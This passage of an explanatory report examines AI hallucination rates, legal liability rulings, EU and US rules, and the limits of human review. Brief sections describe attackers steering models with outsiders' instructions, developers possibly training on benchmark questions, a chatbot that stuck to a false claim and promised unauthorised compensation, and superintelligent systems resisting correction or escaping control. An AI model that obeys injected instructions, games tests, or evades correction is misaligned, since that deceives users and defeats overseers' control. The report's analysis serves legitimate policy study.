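Fable 5.2 leads by a wide margin at the lowest penalty, three models are nearly tied at the middle one, and Argon leads at the highest, where the two Claude models do worse than a program that never answers. The Claude models might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned the penalty, but models in the 2025 experiment did not become cautious enough even when the penalties were stated.

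These results make it hard for a company with a 50 percent error rate to argue that nobody knows how to do better. They don't show that anyone can reach zero, or that Fable 5.2 could match Argon's two errors per 100 while keeping most of its own 79 correct answers.

### One series over time

Because of the October update, a fair comparison over time must use the older version of the test. Google's larger models provide the clearest series. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, had a rate of 88 percent, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower.

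| Model | Released | Hallucination rate | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 88% | 54 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 50% | 55 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |

Wrong answers fell from 40 to eight in less than a year, while correct answers hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from newer models declining questions that earlier ones would have got wrong. A change in grading in August 2026 slightly raised scores across several tests, but the effect was too small to explain the drop in errors.

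OpenAI's rates have been less steady. Jackson and colleagues measured 81 percent for GPT-5 in 2025. The rate was 51 percent for GPT-5.1 soon afterwards, 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol by the summer of 2026, and 51 percent again for GPT-6 Astra. On the new version of the test, it rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this pattern comes from how the rate is calculated. GPT-5 got 39 percent of the questions right and GPT-5.6 Sol about 59 percent, so wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 49 to 38 even as the rate went up. Still, the figures available in mid-2026 gave no reason to predict a steady decline, and a regulator shouldn't assume that each new model will have a lower rate than the last.

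### More use can outweigh fewer errors

The number of false answers people receive depends on how much they use a model as well as on its error rate. Suppose people ask Gemini 3 Pro a million questions as hard as these every day. At 40.5 errors per 100 questions, they would receive 405,000 false answers a day. If its successor, Argon, makes 7.5 errors per 100 and is so much better that people ask it six million such questions a day, they would receive 450,000. The number of errors would rise by 11 percent even though the error rate fell by more than 80 percent. At these error rates, the total rises whenever use grows more than 5.4-fold.

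Court filings may be an example of this. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. That is about 1,400 new cases in 12 months, seven times as many as in all previous years combined. If chatbots had become half as likely to invent a citation, lawyers and litigants would have had to use them about 14 times as much as in all those earlier years to produce that many new cases. In one case, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

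But the tracker's count depends on people as well as chatbots. An invented citation enters it when a chatbot produces one, a lawyer or litigant fails to check it, and a judge or opponent notices. Opponents may have started looking harder after the first scandals, and lawyers may check less carefully as the tools improve. If a tool makes a fifth as many errors but its users miss five times as large a share, the same number reach the court. Nobody can turn these cases into an error rate without a count of the filings people write with AI.

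The recent fall in new cases in Charlotin's worldwide database has the same limitation, since more careful lawyers could have caused it as easily as better models.

### Errors that an attacker provokes

All these rates describe accidental mistakes. Some people also try to make a model fail, for instance by getting it to follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. An average error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that work and reuses them. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

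Security officials and developers are more pessimistic about this problem than about ordinary hallucination. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent such attacks completely, and advised organisations to limit the damage from successful ones. The same month, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams against people. Neither statement rules out large reductions in successful attacks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every test of this kind that it published, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

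OpenAI has an interest in lowering expectations, since it would be held responsible for the failures. The security centre doesn't sell a model, so its agreement carries more weight. A regulator therefore can't rely on a good score on factual questions to show that a model is safe when strangers can attack it.

### What a binding standard would need

Nobody can yet write these numbers into law as they stand, partly because there is no agreed test. Regulators would have to decide which errors count, how heavily to penalise them, and whether to fix the effort setting or require a model to pass at every setting on sale. Voss's headline figure of 4.2 percent for Carbon and the 11 percent in the company's launch report both come from AA-Omniscience, and the gap between them matches the difference between medium and high effort.

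Developers' own figures are not enough to establish error rates. OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the technical document released with the model does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

A standard also needs questions that developers can't train on, or a company could pass by teaching its model the answers, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by recognising the laboratory. Artificial Analysis originally published 600 of its 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. When it launched the new version, it found almost no difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The public questions therefore seem to represent the rest well, but the comparison couldn't detect later cheating, because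 the company had only just released the new public set. Even private questions can reach a developer, because the examiner has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. A regulator would probably need to write new questions for every round.

Regulators would also need checks on models in ordinary use. AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but many people use chatbots that search the web first. A single approval before release would also soon be out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and the rise from 50 to 59 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took about ten weeks. Inspectors could instead examine random samples of real answers, as regulators test cars that customers have been driving, but they would need users' permission or a reliable way to remove private details.

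Court filings are public, so they would be an easier place to start. A court that ran a citation checker on every filing could publish how many citations it checked and how many were invented. If filers also had to disclose their use of AI, the court could work out how often AI-assisted filings contain an invented case.

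## Legal duties to reduce language model errors

Courts can't wait for an agreed test of error rates, because people are already suing over false answers. In each case, the judges have to decide whether the company could have prevented the error. In December 2025, a court in Hangzhou, China, treated hallucination as a limit of present technology and dismissed a user's claim. In May 2026, a court in Munich held that Google could check its AI summaries and ordered it to stop making false statements about two publishers.

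### Hangzhou: customary safeguards are enough

In June 2025 a man asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and the chatbot described a campus that doesn't exist. It stuck to the claim when he objected. After he produced evidence, it told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

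The full judgment is not public, but the court released a summary, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons analyses in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The judges first held that the chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company, because a chatbot is not a legal person, the company had not used it to make that offer, and the man could not reasonably rely on what it told him.

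Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) objects in general to letting companies disown, when it suits them, what their chatbots tell people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him or her about refunds. But the two cases are compatible, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, which gave the passenger good reason to believe it. Air Canada's error was also much easier to prevent, since a chatbot that only has to explain one company's refund rules can copy them from a web page.

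The Hangzhou judges classed the chatbot as a service, not a product. Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable no matter how careful it was, while the user of a service has to prove that the provider was at fault. The judges reasoned that chatbots lack stable quality measures that an inspector could check, and that liability without fault would hold back innovation. The first reason may not last, because a standard test of error rates would give inspectors such a measure.

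A provider is at fault if it neglects one of three duties:

- It must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. For ordinary facts, it must take effective measures to improve accuracy, but it doesn't have to guarantee that answers are right.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give stronger warnings on questions about personal safety or property.
- It must use the industry's standard technical measures, so that its reliability reaches the market average. Services for health, counselling or companionship have to do more.

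The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and next to the chat. It had also completed the government's security assessments, and it gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards. The lawyer Ivy Liang says that having the model look up documents before it answers has also helped Chinese providers defend themselves.

The judges thought that checking every answer from a general chatbot was not technically feasible at present. They therefore treated hallucination as irreducible with known methods, and they expect the duty to change as methods change. Their standard is close to a best-available-technology standard, but it requires firms to match the average performer instead of the best.

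Even an average can make an industry improve if courts keep recalculating it. Suppose three providers give 2, 7 and 18 wrong answers per 100, an average of 9. If the worst provider improves to 9, the average falls to 6. If the two weaker providers then improve to 6, it falls to about 4.7. The requirement approaches 2, the rate of the best provider, but never goes below it. In Hangzhou, however, the judges considered whether the company had the usual safeguards, not how often its chatbot was wrong, so even this modest pressure may be missing.

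The man also hadn't shown any harm, since the false answer about the campus didn't affect his later decisions. He would probably have lost whatever the judges thought about the technology. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final, but it doesn't settle what a provider owes someone harmed by a false answer.

### Munich: Google answers for its own summaries

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the ordinary search results. It began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. Six days later, a second search produced a summary that added a claim about unexpected invoices for "premium packages", supposedly sent after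 phone calls that many customers could not remember. The model had confused the publisher with other companies, and its first listed source was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

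In LG München I (2026), its ruling of May 28, the Munich Regional Court forbade Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had relied on a rule that protects ordinary search engines in Germany. Because a search engine can't vet the whole web, it only has to act once somebody reports an obvious violation. The judges gave several reasons for not extending that protection to AI Overviews:

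- Google's model had put the answer in its own words and order, and only Google could influence how the model worked.
- Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages.
- The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages for claims that the pages didn't contain, so without a claim against Google they would have had no remedy.
- People can search the web perfectly well without AI Overviews, so the old worry about making search engines unworkable did not apply.

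Google also argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can follow the links to check them. The judges replied that an overview is complete in itself and would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it. Warning readers that an answer may be wrong does little for the company it misdescribes.

Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence. The judges held that Google could check an overview by comparing it with its source pages. In effect, they required Google to prove that the problem was unsolvable, as the head of the EPA had tried to require of carmakers in 1972.

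The comparison would have caught the invented link between the publishers and the dubious companies, but not the claims about poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived, which came from customer complaints on review sites. Because such claims damage a reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and the judges didn't accept anonymous reviews as proof. A model's summary can therefore be unlawful even when it matches its sources.

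Checking would also remove many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that 91 percent of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked pages did not support 56 percent of the correct ones. If Google hid every unsupported overview, then for every 100 overviews it would hide about 51 correct ones and at most nine wrong ones. Google could reduce this loss by looking for better sources first. The judges didn't have to weigh the loss because they considered the whole feature dispensable.

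### What the Munich order requires

The Munich ruling is narrow. German law allows an injunction against whoever causes a violation, even if they were careful, but damages normally require fault. The Munich publishers sought an injunction and the man in Hangzhou sought damages, which partly explains why the rulings differ. The Munich judges also left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains, because these publishers had already complained twice.

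By the time of the hearing, the search produced different overviews, including one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding promise and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims. The impossibility of guaranteeing zero errors therefore counted against Google in Munich, although it had helped the provider in Hangzhou.

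Google can obey the order without a better model, for example by blocking certain statements about these two companies. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that Google's safest course would be to stop its AI from making negative statements about any company or person. People who ask whether a suspicious email is a scam would then get no useful answer. As a first step, TCI Law suggests replacing the small grey note at the end of each overview with a prominent warning at the top. But the judges' reasoning about the publishers' lack of a remedy would still apply with a larger warning.

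The injunction is provisional, and Google said on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Other German courts have not settled the matter. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend towards liability in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, though the Hamm ruling can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and the claimant lost because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land.

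Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court went against the trend. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI search results on imitations of its scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges saw the search company as a technology provider whose users understand that the summaries come from other websites. The case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than an invented accusation, so a higher court could uphold both decisions.

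### Walters v. OpenAI: which precaution was missing?

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. It produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon found out the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

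The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, on several independent grounds. Riehl had seen warnings about errors and had reason to doubt the answer, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had suffered no harm. He also had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, because the company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about the rest. Walters argued in effect that a careful company would not release a system that makes things up, but the judge considered that this standard would impose liability without fault.

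To win on negligence, a future claimant will probably have to name a precaution that OpenAI could have taken and didn't. That was difficult in 2023 but is easier now that leading models differ so much in how often they give wrong answers. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that some claimants will argue that a model is defectively designed because it predictably produces harmful falsehoods. In many American states they would have to show that a safer design was feasible, and a competitor's product with far fewer errors would be good evidence of that. However, that product could be worse in other ways, such as declining to answer half of the questions.

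### The right to accurate data

European law imposed a duty of accuracy long before chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. A serious violation can cost a company 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this duty in complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, was about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. The second, in March 2025, was for a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and received a made-up story that he had murdered his children (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026, *Accuracy paradox*). The group asked Norway's regulator to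 make OpenAI delete the story and adjust its model.

The right to a correction assumes that somebody can find the wrong entry and change it, as in a customer database. A language model has no separate entry for a birthday. If regulators insisted that OpenAI correct the model itself and keep the rest of its answers about the person, the GDPR could become a technology-forcing standard. But the law requires reasonable steps, and a filter that stops the model from discussing somebody may count as one. Such a filter would be a good result for the Norwegian man, since ChatGPT should not have been writing his biography, but a poor one for a politician or an author.

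Regulators' advice so far relies on existing methods. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority recommends looking up documents, setting a minimum confidence and having people review the output. The GDPR protects only living people, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with errors more directly, but only in certain systems. Its main safety duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot is usually outside this group unless someone uses it for one of these purposes.

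The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the EU had applied the same phrase to medical devices. The Commission insisted in 2010 that cost was no excuse for leaving a risk in place. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers eventually accepted state-of-the-art safeguards as proof that a company had done everything possible, which turned an apparently absolute duty into a best-available-technology standard.

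Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed companies to weigh costs and benefits openly. The final Act is a compromise. Companies must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control what they can't eliminate, and inform the businesses that use the system. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase "technically feasible" excuses failures that no known method can reduce. It doesn't mention cost, but another paragraph limits the duty to risks that a company can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, so cost can still be considered.

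For most high-risk uses, the company makes the judgement itself because it certifies its own system. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a number, and makes companies state their system's level in the instructions. Buyers can compare these figures only if every company has to use the same formula.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It did not argue that companies were unable to make their systems accurate enough. The delay is therefore more like that of the air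 bag rule, which had to wait for a reliable crash dummy, than the suspension of the car emission limits.

A different EU law may put more pressure on developers. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, so the Hangzhou court's distinction doesn't apply. A company can be liable without fault if a defect kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys data. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, but this doesn't cover hallucination, which every developer knows about. Claimants still have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and damage to a reputation doesn't count.

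### Four proposals from legal scholars

Existing legal duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions and state institutions. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a further duty for providers to minimise "careless speech", bring their models closer to reliable sources, and represent a range of views. Careless speech is their term for confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or missing viewpoints that gradually degrade what people know. They worry about it more than about glaring fabrications. They consider the best precedent to be a 2013 German ruling that held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions. The Munich judges later considered the same ruling and decided that AI Overviews went well beyond what it covered.

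Lidsky and Daves (2025), by contrast, regard hallucinations as inevitable and sometimes even desirable. In *Inevitable Errors*, they want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human mistakes. Developers would have to warn users and keep search records for a limited time, so that victims could prove what the model had written. The law would then treat developers as distributors of information, like bookshops, which in American law are generally liable only if they knew or had reason to know about the falsehood. A user who carelessly repeated a hallucination would be treated like a journalist who relied on an unreliable source.

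These proposals would produce similar results in the Munich case, because Google knew about the false claims and similar ones appeared again eight days later. They differ on errors that nobody has reported. Under the first proposal, a regulator could act against a model that often gets small things wrong, even without a victim. Under the second, a developer with clear warnings and good records would face little legal risk from its model's first false statement about anyone.

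The inevitability of errors is a weak reason to give companies that much protection. The mathematical arguments support the claim that errors will never reach zero, but a company that gives 40 wrong answers per 100 would get the same protection as one that gives two. Lidsky and Daves could fix this by limiting the protection to companies that keep up with the best available methods. The duty they propose to keep records is valuable under any of these rules, since nobody can investigate an answer that wasn't saved.

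The duty to tell the truth has a different weakness. A court can establish whether a campus exists, but it would struggle to decide whether a summary of a political dispute is oversimplified. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that careless speech is hard to measure. A company can't work towards a standard it can't measure, and a regulator who tried to enforce such a standard would have great power over what models tell people about controversial subjects.

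Li and colleagues think regulators already pay too much attention to accuracy. In their "accuracy paradox", a model that is right more often earns more trust, so people stop checking and the remaining errors do more damage. Accuracy also doesn't measure flattery, subtle persuasion, or the false impression that everyone agrees. They don't want developers to stop improving accuracy, but they want other protections too, such as models that express uncertainty.

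This conceptual argument doesn't show how often the extra trust outweighs the reduction in errors. Misplaced trust is a good reason to test how people use a model as well as what it writes, but not a good reason to leave the error rate alone, since the Norwegian man's complaint was that the story was false. The paradox also weakens Lidsky and Daves's argument more than that of Wachter and colleagues, because Lidsky and Daves rely on warnings, which people learn to ignore as a model improves.

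A fourth approach is to apply ordinary negligence law to developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues warned in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, that developers who don't follow the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their liability. A common test of negligence in the United States compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra check costs a tenth of a cent per answer and prevents one error per million answers, with an average harm of $5,000. The check costs $1,000 per million answers and prevents $5,000 in harm, so a company that leaves it out would be negligent under this test.

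Following custom is not always a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but anyone could buy one. This standard is stricter than the one in Hangzhou, where the usual safeguards were enough, but it still applies only where a precaution already exists.

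### Which of these duties forces technology?

| Duty | Assumption about errors | Cheapest way to comply | Pressure to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (Hangzhou) | Not fixable with present methods | Warnings and customary safeguards | Weak |
| Injunction (Munich) | The company can check its statements | Block the statements | Moderate, if many victims sue |
| Negligence (*Walters*) | Some errors will remain after reasonable care | Adopt precautions that cost less than the harm | Weak beyond known methods |
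| Accuracy of personal data (GDPR) | Companies can correct or erase errors | Refuse to discuss the person | Strong only if refusing isn't enough |
| High-risk duties (AI Act) | Some risk will remain | Document state-of-the-art safeguards | Weak, and not yet in force |
| Duty to tell the truth (Wachter and colleagues) | Companies can reduce errors | Depends on how regulators measure truth | Strong only with a measurable target |
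| Breathing space (Lidsky and Daves) | Errors are inevitable | Warn users and keep records | Very weak |

None of these duties is a technology-forcing standard, because none sets a level of performance that existing models can't reach. The Munich order and the GDPR come closest, since they require a result and not just an effort. But a company can satisfy both with a filter, which is an old technique, and neither penalizes the company for the useful answers that the filter removes.

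Liability without fault could in theory force companies to invent ways to prevent errors, even if the law set no numerical limit on errors. A company that pays for all the harm its errors cause would gain from every error it learned to prevent, including those that nobody yet knows how to prevent. In practice, it pays only when a victim notices, sues and wins. If a model makes a million false statements about people, and 20 of those people each win $100,000, the company pays an average of $2 per false statement. It would not spend $3 per statement to prevent them, even if each caused an average of $50 in harm.

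## Limits on where AI may be used

Even if companies pay for only a small part of the harm their models cause, lawmakers can reduce that harm by keeping the models away from the people and tasks most exposed to it. These limits don't require better models. Better models could make them unnecessary if lawmakers adopted them only because of model errors, but lawmakers often have other reasons too.

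### Therapy, schools and courts

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but need the client's written consent to use it on a recorded session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

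The law's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified, licensed people deliver therapy. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces it, gave a different reason. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes him objecting to programs that pull information from all over the internet and generate responses "that harm patients". Developers could in principle fix harmful responses, but they can't get a program licensed, because Illinois licenses only individuals. Even a program that helped every client would be illegal. The law has no expiry date and sets no test that a program could pass to be allowed.

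There is already some evidence that AI therapy can work. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 106 people used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks while 104 others were on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among depressed users, more than in the waiting-list group. But the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment rather than a therapist, and researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in.

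The Illinois law also exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A general chatbot might therefore be exempt even if thousands of people confide in it every night. The law would then mainly stop products that developers had designed and tested for therapy.

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City had banned student use in elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. New York's ban stops applying to students when they reach high school, regardless of how the technology changes.

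Few studies of AI in schools can test cause and effect. A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found only 52 among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. These results support a rule about how students use AI rather than a complete ban, but a teacher marking homework can't easily tell whether a chatbot explained the problem or solved it.

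Courts have mostly placed lighter restrictions on lawyers. In May 2023, just after news broke that lawyers in New York had filed a brief full of invented cases, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued an order on AI. Lawyers had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its text against a traditional legal source. Starr wrote that these programs make things up, have sworn no oath, and owe no loyalty to a client or to the law. Anyone who thought a program was accurate enough for legal briefing could ask the court for permission to use it. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned the use of AI to prepare filings, except for ordinary search engines and legal databases. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Starr's, proposed a certificate similar to his but dropped the idea in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing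 rules already made them responsible for whatever they filed.

The duty to check has not stopped invented citations. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* counts 979 cases in Charlotin's database as of March 1, 2026, and the total had more than doubled by the autumn. There might have been many more cases without the duty, and the database covers countries with different rules, so we can't tell from these numbers how well certificates work.

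### Would a perfect model end the restriction?

Many schools keep calculators out of some arithmetic tests, even though calculators almost never make mistakes, because children are supposed to learn to calculate. The same reasoning supports keeping chatbots out of some classrooms. A model that wrote flawless essays would make the problem worse, because students would have more reason to hand in its work and teachers would find it harder to notice.

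Starr requires the certificate mostly because AI makes errors. If a program never invented a case, checking its citations would be a waste of time. But Starr's argument about the oath would still apply, and so would the Illinois licence requirement. Some restrictions hardly depend on error. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of *social scoring*, however accurate the scores are. In these, an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then penalises them in an unrelated part of life.

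When a rule rests both on doubts about how well AI performs and on a belief that people should have access to a human, it is hard to know when the rule should end. Illinois could separate these reasons by, for example, letting a chatbot treat mild anxiety after trials showed that it did at least as well as licensed therapists and referred dangerous cases to a person. Legislators who would still object because they think a suffering person should be able to talk to another human being could defend that position openly. It is a reasonable view, but no trial can confirm or refute it, and people who can't afford a therapist may disagree.

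### How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

The commonest compromise is to let the model do the work and require a person to check it. Illinois does this for treatment plans and Starr did it for legal filings. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it generally requires two people to confirm a match by a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. The benefit depends on a simple product:

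errors that get through = errors the model makes × share the reviewer misses

If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, ten errors get through. Laws that require review rarely limit the share of errors a reviewer may miss.

Automation bias can be large even for experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the X-rays.

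| Radiologists | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong classification more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They all had the same image as the supposed AI and were qualified to judge it themselves.

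A wrong suggestion from AI can also mislead people who would have been right on their own. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants. One task was a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who had GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. A ban on AI would therefore have improved results on the first kind of task but worsened them on the second, and the consultants couldn't easily tell which kind they had.

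Reviewers also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

Haber argues that more advanced models become more dangerous, partly because polished mistakes are harder to detect. The luggage experiment supports the point about detection but not the conclusion. In 1,000 pictures, the volunteers would miss 35 tools when tools were most common, 16 at the middle frequency and three when they were rarest. Making the tools 50 times rarer cut the number missed by a factor of about 12. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a better model still reduces the errors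 that get through, but by less than the fall in its own error rate suggests. Haber also claims that error rates rise as models improve, citing reports from 2025. Wrong answers from Google's models have fallen sharply since then, which contradicts this as a general rule.

A rule requiring human review moves part of the failure from the machine to the reviewer. It can also move the blame, as when a lawyer is fined for a citation that a chatbot invented. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The car safety reformers of the 1960s avoided a similar mistake by refusing to rely on drivers paying attention all the time.

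But the reviewer's failure isn't permanent. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see how many the screeners catch, and a hospital or law firm could plant known errors in the same way. A regulator could then set a minimum catch rate instead of just requiring a signature. Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although participants liked them less than ordinary explanations.

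Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Software can look up a case citation in seconds, so a lawyer has little excuse for missing an invented one. A therapist who has met the client can notice an unsuitable treatment plan. But someone who receives a summary of 500 pages has to read all 500 to find what it leaves out, which leaves little reason to use the model.

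### Superintelligence and the problem of control

Reviewers are also little help if the system they review is more capable than they are and may resist correction. *Superintelligence* usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. Many researchers worry that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want, or how to stop it if it doesn't.

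In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the call, which says the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The first condition treats control as a problem that science might solve, but the second would let the public keep the ban even after scientists had solved it.

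Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. The act defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process. These other systems would then need approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

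One argument for a permanent ban can be that the risk is irreducible, in the sense that it can never be zero. That is a weak reason to ban a heater, but it matters more if one failure could be irreversible. Suppose each superintelligent system had a one in 10,000 chance per year of permanently escaping human control, and 200 of them ran for ten years. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18 percent. Nobody knows the real probability, which may be negligible or far higher. The ban would also apply to a perfectly obedient system that could overthrow the government, which makes sense because its owner might order it to.

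The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that such a pause should end once people have much better ideas about regulation and *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

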